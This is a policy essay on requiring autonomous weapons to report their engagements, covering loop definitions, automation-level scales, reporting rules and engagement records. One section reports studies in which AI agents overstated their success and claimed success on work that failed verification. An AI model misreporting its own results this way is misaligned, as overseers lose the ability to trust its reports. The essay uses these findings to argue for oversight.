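# Requiring weapons that act without a human decision to report what they did

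## What it means for a person to be out of the loop

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Armed forces have used some such weapons for decades, mainly to protect ships and bases from incoming fire. Advances in artificial intelligence have widened what these weapons could do, and the war in Ukraine has given armies a reason to want more of them, because jamming there disrupts remotely piloted aircraft. Much of the public argument is about whether a person should have to approve each attack. A narrower rule would require a weapon that attacks without such approval to report to a person what it did.

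The Phalanx Close-In Weapon System is a large Gatling gun that the US Navy has deployed since 1980 to defend ships at short range. A person normally controls it directly. When more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode, and the gun then engages them faster than any human could. Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Navy has relied on Phalanx against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. If the gun shoots down a missile in automatic mode, nobody chose that missile as a target, but the crew will almost certainly know about it because the gun is on their own ship.

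Horowitz, whose former office in the Pentagon rewrote the US policy on these weapons, also describes a hypothetical future air-to-air missile for use where communications do not work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile. The missile then turns on its seeker, searches for a target with a computer vision algorithm and steers into what it finds. Nobody can override it after launch. Again, no person chooses the particular aircraft it hits, and this time quite possibly no person will learn which aircraft it was.

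An engagement is one attack by the weapon on one target. The gun and the missile are alike in who decides on an engagement, but they differ in who is told about it. A duty to report can change only who is told.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about these weapons usually describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if the machine needs their approval before each attack. A person is on the loop if the machine attacks by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A person is out of the loop if the machine, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no one approving or supervising each attack.

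None of these definitions includes being told what the weapon did. Someone on the loop does need some reporting while the attack is still under way, since nobody can stop an attack they don't know about. Someone out of the loop is still out of it whether they receive a full account one second after the attack or never receive one. A report that arrives after the shot does not make the shot a human decision and can only affect what people do next.

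The terms describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. The operator of a Phalanx is in the loop until the operator flips a switch. Horowitz gives another example, the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft. These are uncrewed, and a human pilot flying with them is meant to oversee their use of force. He imagines a second generation, with updated software, that is authorized to launch missiles at enemy bombers once it identifies them. The two generations might look much the same from the outside. A reporting duty that applies to a list of weapon types will therefore miss cases that a duty applying to each autonomous engagement would catch.

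Outside the military, the terms are used more loosely. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*, a 2024 guide, illustrates "human-on-the-loop" with a nurse who considers a model's finding that a patient is ineligible for emergency care, judges it wrong and overrides it. Under the definitions above, the nurse's role depends on what happens if the nurse does nothing. The nurse is in the loop if the finding takes effect only after the nurse has looked at it, and on the loop if it takes effect unless the nurse objects in time.

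Horowitz would stop describing weapons in terms of a loop. He thinks the language implies continuous human oversight of each shot, which even ordinary weapons do not have, and that officials confuse a tactical loop, which covers a single attack, with an operational loop, which covers the whole use of force. In his missile example, two people exercised judgement before launch, and "out of the loop" makes it easy to forget them. His warning is fair for policy speeches, but the terms remain useful for a reporting duty if they refer to single engagements. When no person approved or supervised an engagement, a report may be the only way to learn what happened.

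### Intervention, communication and the word "can"

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". In Geneva, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) is drafting elements of a possible international instrument. Its *Rolling text* (2025), which has only provisional consensus, covers systems able to find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". Neither definition mentions communication, so a weapon could stream video to its operator throughout an attack and still meet both, provided it did not need the operator to do anything.

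The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), a bill Senator Schiff introduced on 8 June, goes further. Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes the phrase "without further intervention by or communication with a human operator". This seems at first to conflict with a reporting duty, because the law would require a weapon to communicate after defining it as one that acts without communication.

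The answer lies in the word "can", which all three definitions contain. It describes an ability. A surgeon can operate without writing notes afterwards, and a hospital can still insist on the notes. In the same way, a weapon able to attack without contacting anyone may carry a transmitter and use it after every shot. It stays autonomous, because it could have attacked just as well with the transmitter off. The definitions settle which weapons a rule covers and leave open what the rule demands of them. (The bill itself demands feedback to human operators from the weapons it defines in this way.)

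The extra words could still cause difficulty if a manufacturer built a weapon that cannot fire until it has sent a message, then argued that it cannot engage "without communication" and so falls outside the definition. On a literal reading, the argument fails because the bill covers systems that can identify, select *or* engage targets, and this weapon can still identify and select them without communicating. But the "or" makes the definition very broad. It includes weapons that only identify targets by themselves, which the bill elsewhere classes as semi-autonomous. If a later draft replaced "or" with "and", as in the US directive and the Geneva text, the manufacturer's weapon would fall outside the definition. A drafter who wants a reporting duty would do better to define the weapon by intervention alone and put communication in the duty.

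S. 4697 expressly includes supervised weapons, which a person can override, if they can select and engage targets without further input. The directive's use of "can" has the same effect, since it covers a weapon that can act without an operator even if an operator is able to intervene. "Autonomous weapon" in this sense therefore includes weapons with a person on the loop as well as those with a person out of it.

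Law does not bind machines, so a rule that "the machine must report" is shorthand for a duty on people to build, field and use only weapons that report. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how wars are fought and who and what may be attacked, and the Geneva text states explicitly that IHL's obligations fall on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals.

### The ten-level scale

The best-known attempt to describe what a machine does and what it tells people comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. Fully autonomous machines for that work did not exist, so Sheridan and Verplank set out levels of automation between fully manual and fully computer control.

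Most later writers use the shortened list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 a few and at level 4 just one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. The person is in the loop up to level 5 and roughly on the loop at level 6. From level 7 upwards no one approves the action or gets a chance to veto it.

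| Level | Wording of the shortened list | Who chooses the action | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" | The machine | A person, every time |
| 8 | "informs the human only if asked" | The machine | A person who asks |
| 9 | "informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to" | The machine | A person, when the software so determines |
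| 10 | "decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human" | The machine | Unclear from the wording |

Levels 7, 8 and 9 correspond to three rules that a law could impose or forbid: mandatory reporting, reporting on request and discretionary reporting. A system could "decide" at level 9 without anything like a mind, since a software threshold that suppresses messages about routine events would be enough.

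Level 10 is harder to pin down because "ignoring the human" might mean that the machine takes no instructions, or that it also gives no account of itself. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes level 10 as the machine performing the entire task without assistance or direction. That fits the first reading and leaves open whether the machine reports what it did.

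The shortened list is a poor guide on this point because it condenses a three-page table into ten lines. According to Johnson and colleagues, the original had separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does, with arrows between them, and it listed "tell" as its own function, alongside others such as "select action", "approve action" and "start action". A footnote allowed for other variations. The shortening may also have changed the bottom of the scale. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest levels of 1978 as ones where a person does everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision, whereas level 1 of the short list gives the computer no part. A rule about weapons that report to nobody should therefore describe that behavior explicitly rather than refer to "level 10".

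The short list also doesn't make clear when the machine informs the person. Inagaki (2004), in *Function Allocation between Humans and Machines*, uses a version in which any report at levels 8 and 9 comes "after execution". He adds a level 6.5, at which the machine tells the person what it is going to do and then does it. In his example, a car's sensors detect that the vehicle ahead is braking hard. At level 6.5 the car announces that it is braking as it brakes, and at level 7 it reports the braking afterwards. Inagaki warns that a report after the fact may leave the driver startled and unsure what the car is doing, and the earlier announcement is meant to reduce that risk. The driver has no veto at either level. A weapon could likewise announce an attack a moment before making it, but a person who heard the announcement would be no more in the loop than one told afterwards.

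### One ladder for two questions

The main criticism of the scale is that it treats a change in reporting as a change in autonomy. In the table, the machine's power to act is the same from level 7 to level 9, and only its reporting changes. Johnson and colleagues complain that the scale mixes work on the task itself, such as choosing and starting an action, with teamwork, such as asking, approving and telling. They also doubt that the levels form an order, arguing that whether starting an action or telling someone about it counts for more depends on what the action is and what there is to report. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticizes the scale for using a single dimension. Its caption for the scale includes the word "mind-limiting", and it argues that designers should aim for high automation and high human control together, which a scale running from one to the other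 cannot represent.

For weapons, the defect has practical effects. The ladder has no separate level for a machine that waits for approval, attacks, and then fails to report whether it hit the approved target, because level 5 covers only the approval. A government could claim credit for moving a weapon "down" from level 9 to level 7 without giving anyone any say over its attacks. A weapon that gave its operator a veto but reported only on request would be at level 6 for one purpose and level 8 for another. Johnson and colleagues illustrate the original table with almost exactly this case, in which the computer selects an action, informs the person in time to stop it, and afterwards reports what it did only if asked.

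Defenders of the scale reply that nobody should have treated it as a standard. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, grants that such scales mainly address who has the authority to make the final decision, but says they were never meant as rigid design criteria. They helped engineers picture a range of possible designs and gave them a language for arguing about it. Sheridan later wrote, in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the levels were a response to the popular belief that a system was either automated or not. To critics who objected that the scale gave no guidance on its use in design, he replies that the 1978 paper was never meant to give any.

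The original title supports the defence. Johnson and colleagues give it as "Levels of automation in man-computer decision making for a single elemental decisive step". A single engagement is arguably such a step, but a patrol of several hours plainly isn't, because the weapon chooses routes, searches, classifies objects and perhaps attacks several of them.

I think the defence works for the 1978 table but doesn't justify defining legal requirements by level number. Levels 7, 8 and 9 are a useful list of reporting rules. A legal text should remove them from the scale and state separately who must approve an attack and who must be told about it.

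### Gathering, analysing, deciding, acting

In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a model that divides what a machine can automate into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each function can have its own level of automation, so a designer no longer has to place the whole system at one level on a scale.

Inagaki's examples show that a system can automate some of the functions without automating all of them. Radar and sonar gather information automatically. A cockpit display analyses information when it compares an aircraft's position with a terrain database and colours the dangerous ground. A collision-avoidance system that instructs the pilot to climb or descend chooses an action but cannot move the controls, so Inagaki puts it at level 4. Some military aircraft carry a system that does move the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.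 Horowitz's imagined missile automates all four functions after launch, although people have already chosen the mission and when to launch.

Reports can use these four functions to show where an attack went wrong. If a weapon destroys a civilian lorry, its camera may have returned a poor image (gathering), or its software may have mistaken the lorry for a missile launcher despite a good image (analysing). The software may instead have classified the lorry correctly and attacked because someone had set the target list too broadly (deciding), or the weapon may have aimed at a real launcher and hit the lorry beside it (acting). A message that gives only the time and place of the strike covers the last function but not the other three.

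The functions also differ in how much they depend on people's trust. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) cites evidence that automated gathering and analysis can improve human performance even at a reliability as low as 70 per cent. Trust that matches the machine's actual reliability matters more for automated decisions and actions, because the person either complies with the machine's choice or relies on what it does. An operator who activates a weapon and then drops out of the loop must decide whether to rely on it before it fires. Test results and reports from earlier engagements are among the few things that can inform that decision.

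But the four functions do not include informing people. Johnson and colleagues make a broader criticism, that the 2000 model separates kinds of activity but ignores how people and machines depend on one another while carrying them out. A full specification of a weapon needs a setting for each function and a rule for who is told what.

### Records, reports and the people who receive them

That rule has to distinguish a record from a report. A record is the data the machine stores about what it sensed, decided and did. A report is a message, drawn from the record, that reaches a person. A drone may store every image from a flight on a memory card that nobody opens, in which case it has a detailed record but has reported nothing. Or it may send only the words "target destroyed", which is too little detail for anyone to judge whether the attack was lawful. Horowitz's missile is a difficult case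 because its record will probably be destroyed along with the target unless the missile transmits something first.

The U.S. Senate bill has separate provisions for keeping records and informing operators. The first requires records of target selection data, decision logic and human operator actions, in enough detail for a review after the engagement. The second requires feedback to operators on "system status" in real time or near-real time. A weapon could meet the first requirement even if its operator didn't learn of an attack for weeks. If "system status" is read narrowly, a weapon might meet the second by reporting the condition of its sensors and the quality of its data, without reporting that it had fired.

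Which person receives the message matters just as much. The operator is the person who activates the weapon or has the task of receiving its messages. The commander is the person who ordered or authorised its use and is accountable for it. With Phalanx, someone at command level authorises the use of the gun to protect the ship, and an operator switches on the automatic mode. Both may well be aboard the same ship and hear the gun fire, but with other weapons they can be far apart. S. 4697 makes a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. This is the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the system, who could be far from the fighting. Yet the bill's real-time feedback goes to "human operators", a term it does not define. If the operator does not pass the message on, the officer accountable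 for the attack may know no more about it than if the weapon had sent nothing.

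## Choosing when the machine must report

A reporting duty has to specify both when a weapon reports and who receives the report. Three rules for when it reports come from the ten-level scale: mandatory reporting, reporting on request and discretionary reporting. They differ most in who has to notice that an attack went wrong, and therefore in which mistakes stay hidden.

An invented example makes the options easier to compare. Suppose autonomous weapons in one sector carry out 200 engagements in a week, and in ten of them the weapon hits something it should not have attacked. Nobody yet knows which ten. A trained person takes three minutes to read a full report and, we assume for now, recognises every wrong engagement they read about.

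### Mandatory reporting

Here the action itself triggers the report. If the rule covers engagements, the weapon reports each one, whether it destroyed a missile launcher or a bus. In the example, this produces 200 reports, which take ten hours to read. A reader sees the reports of all ten wrong engagements, which neither of the other rules can guarantee, but has to pick them out from 190 reports of attacks that went as intended.

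Hospitals have long dealt with machines that report too much. Researchers filmed 551 hours of care on one unit of a children's hospital to see how nurses responded to bedside monitors. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* reports that the monitors sounded 11,745 alarms, of which 50 required action. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a US government summary of the research, treats the result as a reason to tackle "alarm fatigue", in which people stop responding promptly to alarms that seldom matter. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the number of alarms caused the delay. Some nurses may have correctly judged that an alarm could wait.

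Other hospital evidence mostly supports this. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 found negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately switched alarms off. A unit that receives more reports than it can read might do the same, and the weapon would then comply with the rule without anyone learning what it did. In British hospitals, nurses who received more than 20 software alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, which describes this research, warns that the research relied partly on nurses' self-reports and gives only limited support for a causal claim.

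Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a controlled experiment on faulty alerts. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when its value left a safe range. After practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. One group worked without help, and another had a spoken alert that was always right. The other two groups each had an alert that was wrong in 32 of the 80 trials. One gave false alarms, and the other missed 32 of the 40 times the gauge went out of range.

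| Alert | Average response time to a failure | Response time when the alert correctly sounded | Detection score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | – | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| 32 false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| 32 missed failures | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone alert took more than twice as long to respond as students with no alert, and they detected failures less accurately. They were slow even when the alert was right, probably because they checked the gauge before believing it. They also did worse on the joystick task, including when the alert was silent. Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is attending to other work when it doesn't. In this experiment, misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both. In *Pilot Dependence on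 Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had earlier tracked people's eyes as they flew simulated drones with similar aids. Frequent false alarms drew their gaze towards the raw instrument readings and away from their other tasks.

The experiment is limited evidence about weapons. Each group had at most eight students, the faulty alerts were wrong 40 per cent of the time, and the students knew beforehand which kind of mistake to expect. Some other experiments had different results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that people in driving simulators ignored warnings whether the system was more or less reliable. It also cites studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false alarm rates, and one in which false alarms did some good, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system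 suffered less when it missed a hazard.

A report that a weapon correctly hit its target differs from a false alarm because it is true, even if it leads to no action, as with most of the hospital alarms. The experiment is therefore more relevant to messages marked as urgent, and the hospital evidence to the number of messages. Network security has both problems, false alarms and large numbers of messages. According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), software that looks for intruders on computer networks often produces false alarm rates above 95 per cent, which leaves analysts with hundreds or thousands of false alarms to evaluate. In the example, 95 per cent of the reports need no action.

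Receiving many reports may wear people down in more than one way, and the remedies conflict. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used health records to test whether clinicians override alerts because they have too much to process or because they stop reacting to an alert they have seen many times. Shorter reports would help with overload, but 200 short messages in identical wording might make people even less likely to react.

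None of this matters much when engagements are few. The reports from a patrol that fires three missiles take nine minutes to read, and a commander has no good excuse for skipping them. Mandatory reporting therefore suits weapons that fire rarely and whose mistakes would be grave, such as Horowitz's imagined air-to-air missile. In the example, however, someone would have to read reports for ten hours a week, which makes it hard to assume that they would recognise every error. If a tired reader spotted only half of the ten wrong engagements, mandatory reporting would catch five.

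### Reporting on request

Under this rule, no one receives a record until someone asks for it. People may ask because they suspect something went wrong, for instance after villagers complain about a strike or a patrol finds a burnt-out ambulance. They may also ask for a random sample of records without suspecting anything.

Requesting a report when someone suspects an error is efficient because it targets the likely errors. But the suspicion has to come from a source outside the machine. If a weapon strikes an empty road at night and leaves no survivors or witnesses, nobody asks for a report. The errors that surface are therefore the ones that happened near people who could complain and knew where to do it.

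Operators also become less suspicious of a machine as it builds a good record, so one who has seen 50 correct engagements in a row has little reason to spend time asking about the next. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours, who tend to underestimate the possibility of an error and trust the system too much. Poor performance only partly corrects this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people caught more of a machine's failures when it was less reliable, but still caught fewer than people doing the job by hand.

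A reader who requests records at random doesn't need a reason to suspect any of them. Suppose that 10 of the 200 records are of wrong engagements, and that the reader draws 20, which take an hour to read. The chance that none of the 20 is of a wrong engagement is 190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181, or about 0.34, so the chance of finding at least one is about 66 per cent. On average, the reader would find one and miss nine. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the reader would need 51 records and a little over two and a half hours.

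Finding a wrong engagement takes an hour of reading on average, whether the reader requests records at random or reads them all. With random requests, though, the reader can stop after an hour and still have an unbiased, if rough, estimate of how often the weapon goes wrong. One error in 20 records suggests a rate of 5 per cent, and repeated samples would make the estimate more precise. A legal rule can require random requests, so that checking doesn't depend on anyone's curiosity, and can have someone other than the operator choose the records.

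Reporting on request can also cover events that a duty to report engagements would not. A weapon might track a school bus for a minute, classify it as a troop carrier and lose sight of it before it could fire. Anyone deciding whether to use the weapon again would want to know about that mistake, even though there was no engagement. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* recommends audit trails so that people can review near misses as well as failures. Reporting on request also suits detailed data that few people need every day but an investigator may need badly, and a gun like Phalanx, whose crew already know that it fired.

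### Discretionary reporting

With discretionary reporting, software estimates whether an event deserves a person's attention and reports it only if so. Suppose the weapons in the example flag 15 engagements, of which six were wrong and nine were correct. The reader needs 45 minutes to find the six errors, or seven and a half minutes per error, which is eight times as efficient as either of the other rules. The weapons don't report the other four wrong engagements, so no one gets any sign of them.

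If the weapon's software chooses which engagements to report, the selection will not be random. Suppose it misclassifies a civilian lorry as a missile launcher. If the same classification determines whether the strike is reported, the strike will appear as a routine success. The software is most likely to flag engagements where its confidence was low, such as those with a blurred image or a target that moved behind a building. It is least likely to flag errors made with high confidence, which it will also repeat.

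Recent evidence on how well machines assess their own work comes mainly from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to three AI models, then had the same models estimate the chance that the finished work was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73 per cent, while its true success rate was 35 per cent. The figures were 77 and 22 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. In 72 per cent of the cases where the work had failed, the reviewing model gave it at least a 70 per cent chance of success.

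Suppose the weapon in the example reports an engagement only when its software puts the chance that the engagement was correct below 70 per cent, and that it is overconfident as often as those models were. It would flag about three of the ten wrong engagements and leave the other seven unreported. If it still flagged nine correct ones, the reader would have 12 reports.

| Rule | Reports read | Reading time | Wrong engagements read about | Wrong engagements left unread |
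|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 200 | 10 hours | 10 | 0 |
| On request, 20 at random | 20 | 1 hour | 1 on average | 9 on average |
| Discretionary, better self-assessment | 15 | 45 minutes | 6 | 4 |
| Discretionary, poor self-assessment | 12 | 36 minutes | About 3 | About 7 |

The reader's workload falls as the machine gets worse at detecting its errors. A commander who saw weekly flags drop from 15 to 12 might reasonably conclude that the weapon was improving. If the flagging were no better than random selection, 15 flags would contain 0.75 errors on average.

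The percentages won't carry over to weapons, because programming agents that fail most of their tasks are very different from a weapon that is right 95 per cent of the time, and newer models have replaced all three models tested. Kaddour and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to tell the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The share of failed work that it confidently approved fell from 72 to 45 per cent, although each review cost about twice as much. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered confidence about equally on good and bad work. A weapon that responded in the same way would report more of both its errors and its successes without getting better at telling them apart.

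Other studies suggest that self-assessment fails when people would most want it. *StressWeb* (2026) tested agents that operate websites and found that, once conditions changed, they claimed success up to 5.3 times as often as they achieved it. In combat, an enemy changes conditions on purpose. An agent may also notice an error and still not report it. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), an agent running on the model Opus 4.6 noticed at step 124 of 210 that a bill had the wrong date and planned to correct it, but later claimed success on work that failed verification.

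How often a system reports its own failures can also change between versions that seem otherwise the same. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small language model that they had already trained to say when it had failed at an arithmetic puzzle. They trained it further in 20 separate runs, using the same procedure and rewarding only correct answers. The resulting models were similarly skilled, solving between 34 and 49 per cent of puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 per cent. Even with the same random seed, a change in how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects only rounding, could move that share from 19 to 85 per cent. Small language models are not weapons, but the result is a warning to anyone who approves a weapon's discretionary reports after testing one version of the software, because the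 next update could change what the weapon reports without changing its aim.

Some discretion is still useful, since operators don't need a message each time a battery drops by one per cent. Researchers have proposed hospital software that learns which alerts clinicians act on and suppresses the rest, and single-site studies have shown that this is feasible. When a hospital suppresses a drug alert, the patient's chart, nurse and doctor can still reveal a problem, but there may be no such backup for an attack that nobody watched.

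### A mixed rule

A drafter can combine several reporting rules. A weapon could send a short notice of every use of force and supply the full record whenever someone asks. It could use its own assessment to mark some notices as urgent, but not to withhold any.

If a short notice takes ten seconds to read, the 200 notices take about 33 minutes. The reader then opens the full reports on the 15 engagements that the weapon marked as urgent, which takes another 45 minutes and reveals six errors. The reader spends a further hour checking 20 records chosen at random from the 185 that were not marked. The whole job takes about two hours and 20 minutes and finds, on average, between six and seven of the ten errors.

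This is fewer than mandatory reporting finds on paper, but each of the others now has a notice with a time and a place, so when a complaint arrives someone can match it to an engagement and ask for the record. The random draw also checks the urgency marks. It has about a 37 per cent chance in any one week of finding at least one of the four errors that the software failed to mark, rising to about 84 per cent over four such weeks. If the software marked only three errors, the weekly chance would be about 55 per cent, so the worse the software is at marking its own errors, the sooner people are likely to find out. This works only if the draw comes from the unmarked engagements.

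A simulated reconnaissance mission in *Teammates Instead of Tools* used a similar layout. One person worked with four drones that looked for possible enemies along a set of routes. The screen listed the drones' findings under an "urgent" tab or a "solved" tab and showed which items the person had already opened. The person could still view solved items and could check the camera feeds for anything the drones had missed.

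If each notice made a noise, 200 notices might numb the reader just as 200 full reports would. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may have done extra harm in their experiment partly because each was a sudden sound that pulled attention from other work. Notices of ordinary engagements can go silently into a list, with sound kept for the urgent ones. It is unclear whether this would be enough in a headquarters that receives thousands of notices, and *Cry Wolf* points out that few controlled experiments have been published on analysts who work under such loads.

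A more serious worry is that busy people will read only what the machine marks as urgent, so its output would in practice determine what they know, as it does under discretionary reporting. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) argues that oversight is only as good as the human capacity available for it, and warns against systems that assume a tireless reviewer. It proposes measuring operators' workload and directing their attention to where it matters most. A reporting duty can use that approach to set the order in which notices appear. It should also set aside paid time for the random draw, because an overloaded unit will drop that first.

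Delaying a report can also be justified. Inagaki (2003) explains in *Adaptive Automation* that when a sensor detects an engine fire during take-off, the aircraft may delay the fire bell until it has climbed to, say, 400 feet or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the crew must commit to taking off. An alarm before then might do more harm than good. He adds that engineers learned from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that it is sometimes better to suppress certain alarms. A weapon might likewise hold routine notices while its operator is dealing with an incoming attack. The fire bell's delay is acceptable because it ends at a set height or time, regardless of how a program rates the fire's importance. A reporting duty that permits delay needs a fixed limit of the same kind.

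### Triggers that an inspector can check

The rule must state precisely what triggers a mandatory report. It could require one whenever the weapon releases a munition, crosses a set boundary or loses its communications link. Or it could require one for any "significant" engagement and let the software determine which engagements are significant. The first version is far easier to enforce, although the two may look equally strict as written.

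Suppose a unit starts the week with 40 missiles and ends it with 28. There should be 12 release notices. If there are 11, something is wrong, and an inspector can establish that by counting. Under the "significant" rule, 11 notices might be proper. The manufacturer could say that the software scored the twelfth engagement at 0.48, below the threshold of 0.5. To contest this, the inspector would have to show what the score should have been, which means understanding how the software produced it and arguing about what counts as significant.

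Reporting triggered by specific events is also easier to test before use than reporting based on an assessment of significance. Testers can release a dummy munition, drive the weapon across a line on the map and disconnect its antenna, and they know in advance how many notices to expect. To test an assessment of significance, they would have to agree on the right answer for every staged engagement, and they could not be sure that those engagements resembled the ones the weapon would meet in war.

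Inagaki reaches a similar conclusion about when a machine should take over a task from a person. Designers can trigger the takeover by a defined event, by measurements of the person's workload or by a model of the person's performance. He considers events the most straightforward to implement, provided designers define them properly, because the system only needs to detect that the event has occurred. But he notes that events reflect workload only partially, and that the same event burdens some people more than others. Reporting triggered by events has an equivalent drawback, because a release notice looks the same whether the strike was good or bad.

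Feng and colleagues provide some experimental support for tying a report to a specific cue. They first trained their model to use the phrase "Thanks for the question" in some answers, without linking it to any cue. Across repeated training runs, the model ended up using the phrase anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent of the time. They then added a marker to each prompt and trained the model to use the phrase after marker A and omit it after marker B. All 20 runs followed the rule perfectly halfway through training, and 19 still did at the end. A weapon's designers can avoid relying on learned behaviour, because a switch on the launch rail can trigger the release notice.

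Drafters will spend much of their time on Inagaki's proviso about definitions. "Release" is clear for a missile, which leaves a rail, but an attack drone that circles before diving onto its target is itself the munition. If "release" means launch, the drone may send its notice an hour before the attack, without identifying a target, so for these drones the trigger should be the start of the final dive. A weapon detects a boundary crossing from its estimate of its own position, which jamming can corrupt. If it wrongly places itself inside the boundary, it will send nothing. The definition of "link lost" needs to specify how many seconds of silence count. The operator's equipment can detect that silence too, which is an advantage because the weapon cannot report a failed link over that link.

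Some triggers that sound like events depend on the weapon's own judgment. A rule to report any attack that harms a civilian works only if the weapon can recognise civilians, and its failure to recognise them may have caused the harm. A drafter can often replace such a trigger with one based on facts that people supply beforehand. If planners load the positions of hospitals, schools and refugee camps into the weapon, the rule can require an urgent notice for any attack within 500 metres of a listed site, however the software classified the target.

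## Deciding what the machine must record

Suppose a notice arrives that a weapon has attacked within 500 metres of a hospital. How much more people can find out depends on the data the weapon stored at the time.

### The fields of an engagement record

Suppose an attack drone's software classifies a civilian lorry carrying pipes as a missile launcher, and the drone destroys it. The record must have a separate field for each question that investigators will ask about the attack.

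| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time and position | Which engagement was this, and was the weapon where its commander meant it to be? |
| Software version | Which program and which trained model chose the target, and which other weapons run them? |
| Mission limits in force | Which area, hours, target types and number of attacks had people allowed? |
| Sensor data | What could the weapon detect at the time? |
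| Candidate targets and confidence scores | What else did the software consider, and how close was the choice? |
| Rule that released the weapon | Which conditions had to hold before it fired, and did they? |
| Link status | Could anyone have stopped it? |
| Human inputs | Who activated it, changed its settings or tried to abort, and when? |
| Observed effect | What did it hit, and who or what observed that? |

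The list of required records in S. 4697, the U.S. Senate bill, doesn't expressly include link status, software version or effect. Investigators need link status to distinguish an operator who decided not to abort from one whose abort order never arrived. They need the software version to tell which other weapons might make the same mistake.

The record should include the mission limits as they were stored in the weapon's memory. The commander's signed order is a separate document, and if the two differ, someone probably entered a coordinate or target type incorrectly.

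The record also needs to include the options the software rejected. If a weapon hits a lorry after scoring it 0.91 for "missile launcher" and 0.06 for "lorry", the scores suggest that the model has learned something false about lorries. Scores of 0.51 and 0.47 suggest that it could barely tell the two apart and that someone set the firing threshold too low. These scores aren't reliable probabilities, given how overconfident the programming agents in Kaddour and colleagues' tests were, but investigators can use the gap between them to decide where to look first.

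Often the weapon can't record the effect of its own strike, since a drone that explodes on impact records nothing afterwards. The field for observed effect should therefore name the observer, which might be another drone, a satellite or a patrol. It should also allow the entry "not observed", so that a blank always means somebody failed to fill it in.

### What aircraft, cars and robots record

Larger aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) summarises how the recorders' contents grew. Early recorders stored the time, navigation data, control surface positions and the pilots' control movements. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including sensor readings from inside and outside the aircraft and the heading, speed and altitude selected on the autopilot. Those autopilot settings correspond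 to a weapon's mission limits. Recording them lets an investigator tell whether the machine departed from its settings or followed wrong settings.

A flight recorder stores data in a rugged unit and overwrites the oldest data when full. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) says it usually holds 17 to 25 hours, compared with as little as 30 seconds for a car's crash recorder. Overwriting does little harm in an aircraft because a crash normally ends the recording. But a reusable weapon might attack in its first hour and then patrol for two days, overwriting the data from the attack, so its recorder should lock each engagement record until someone has copied it. Flight recorders also offer little guidance on recording how a machine recognises objects, because an autopilot that holds a heading doesn't have to identify shapes on the ground.

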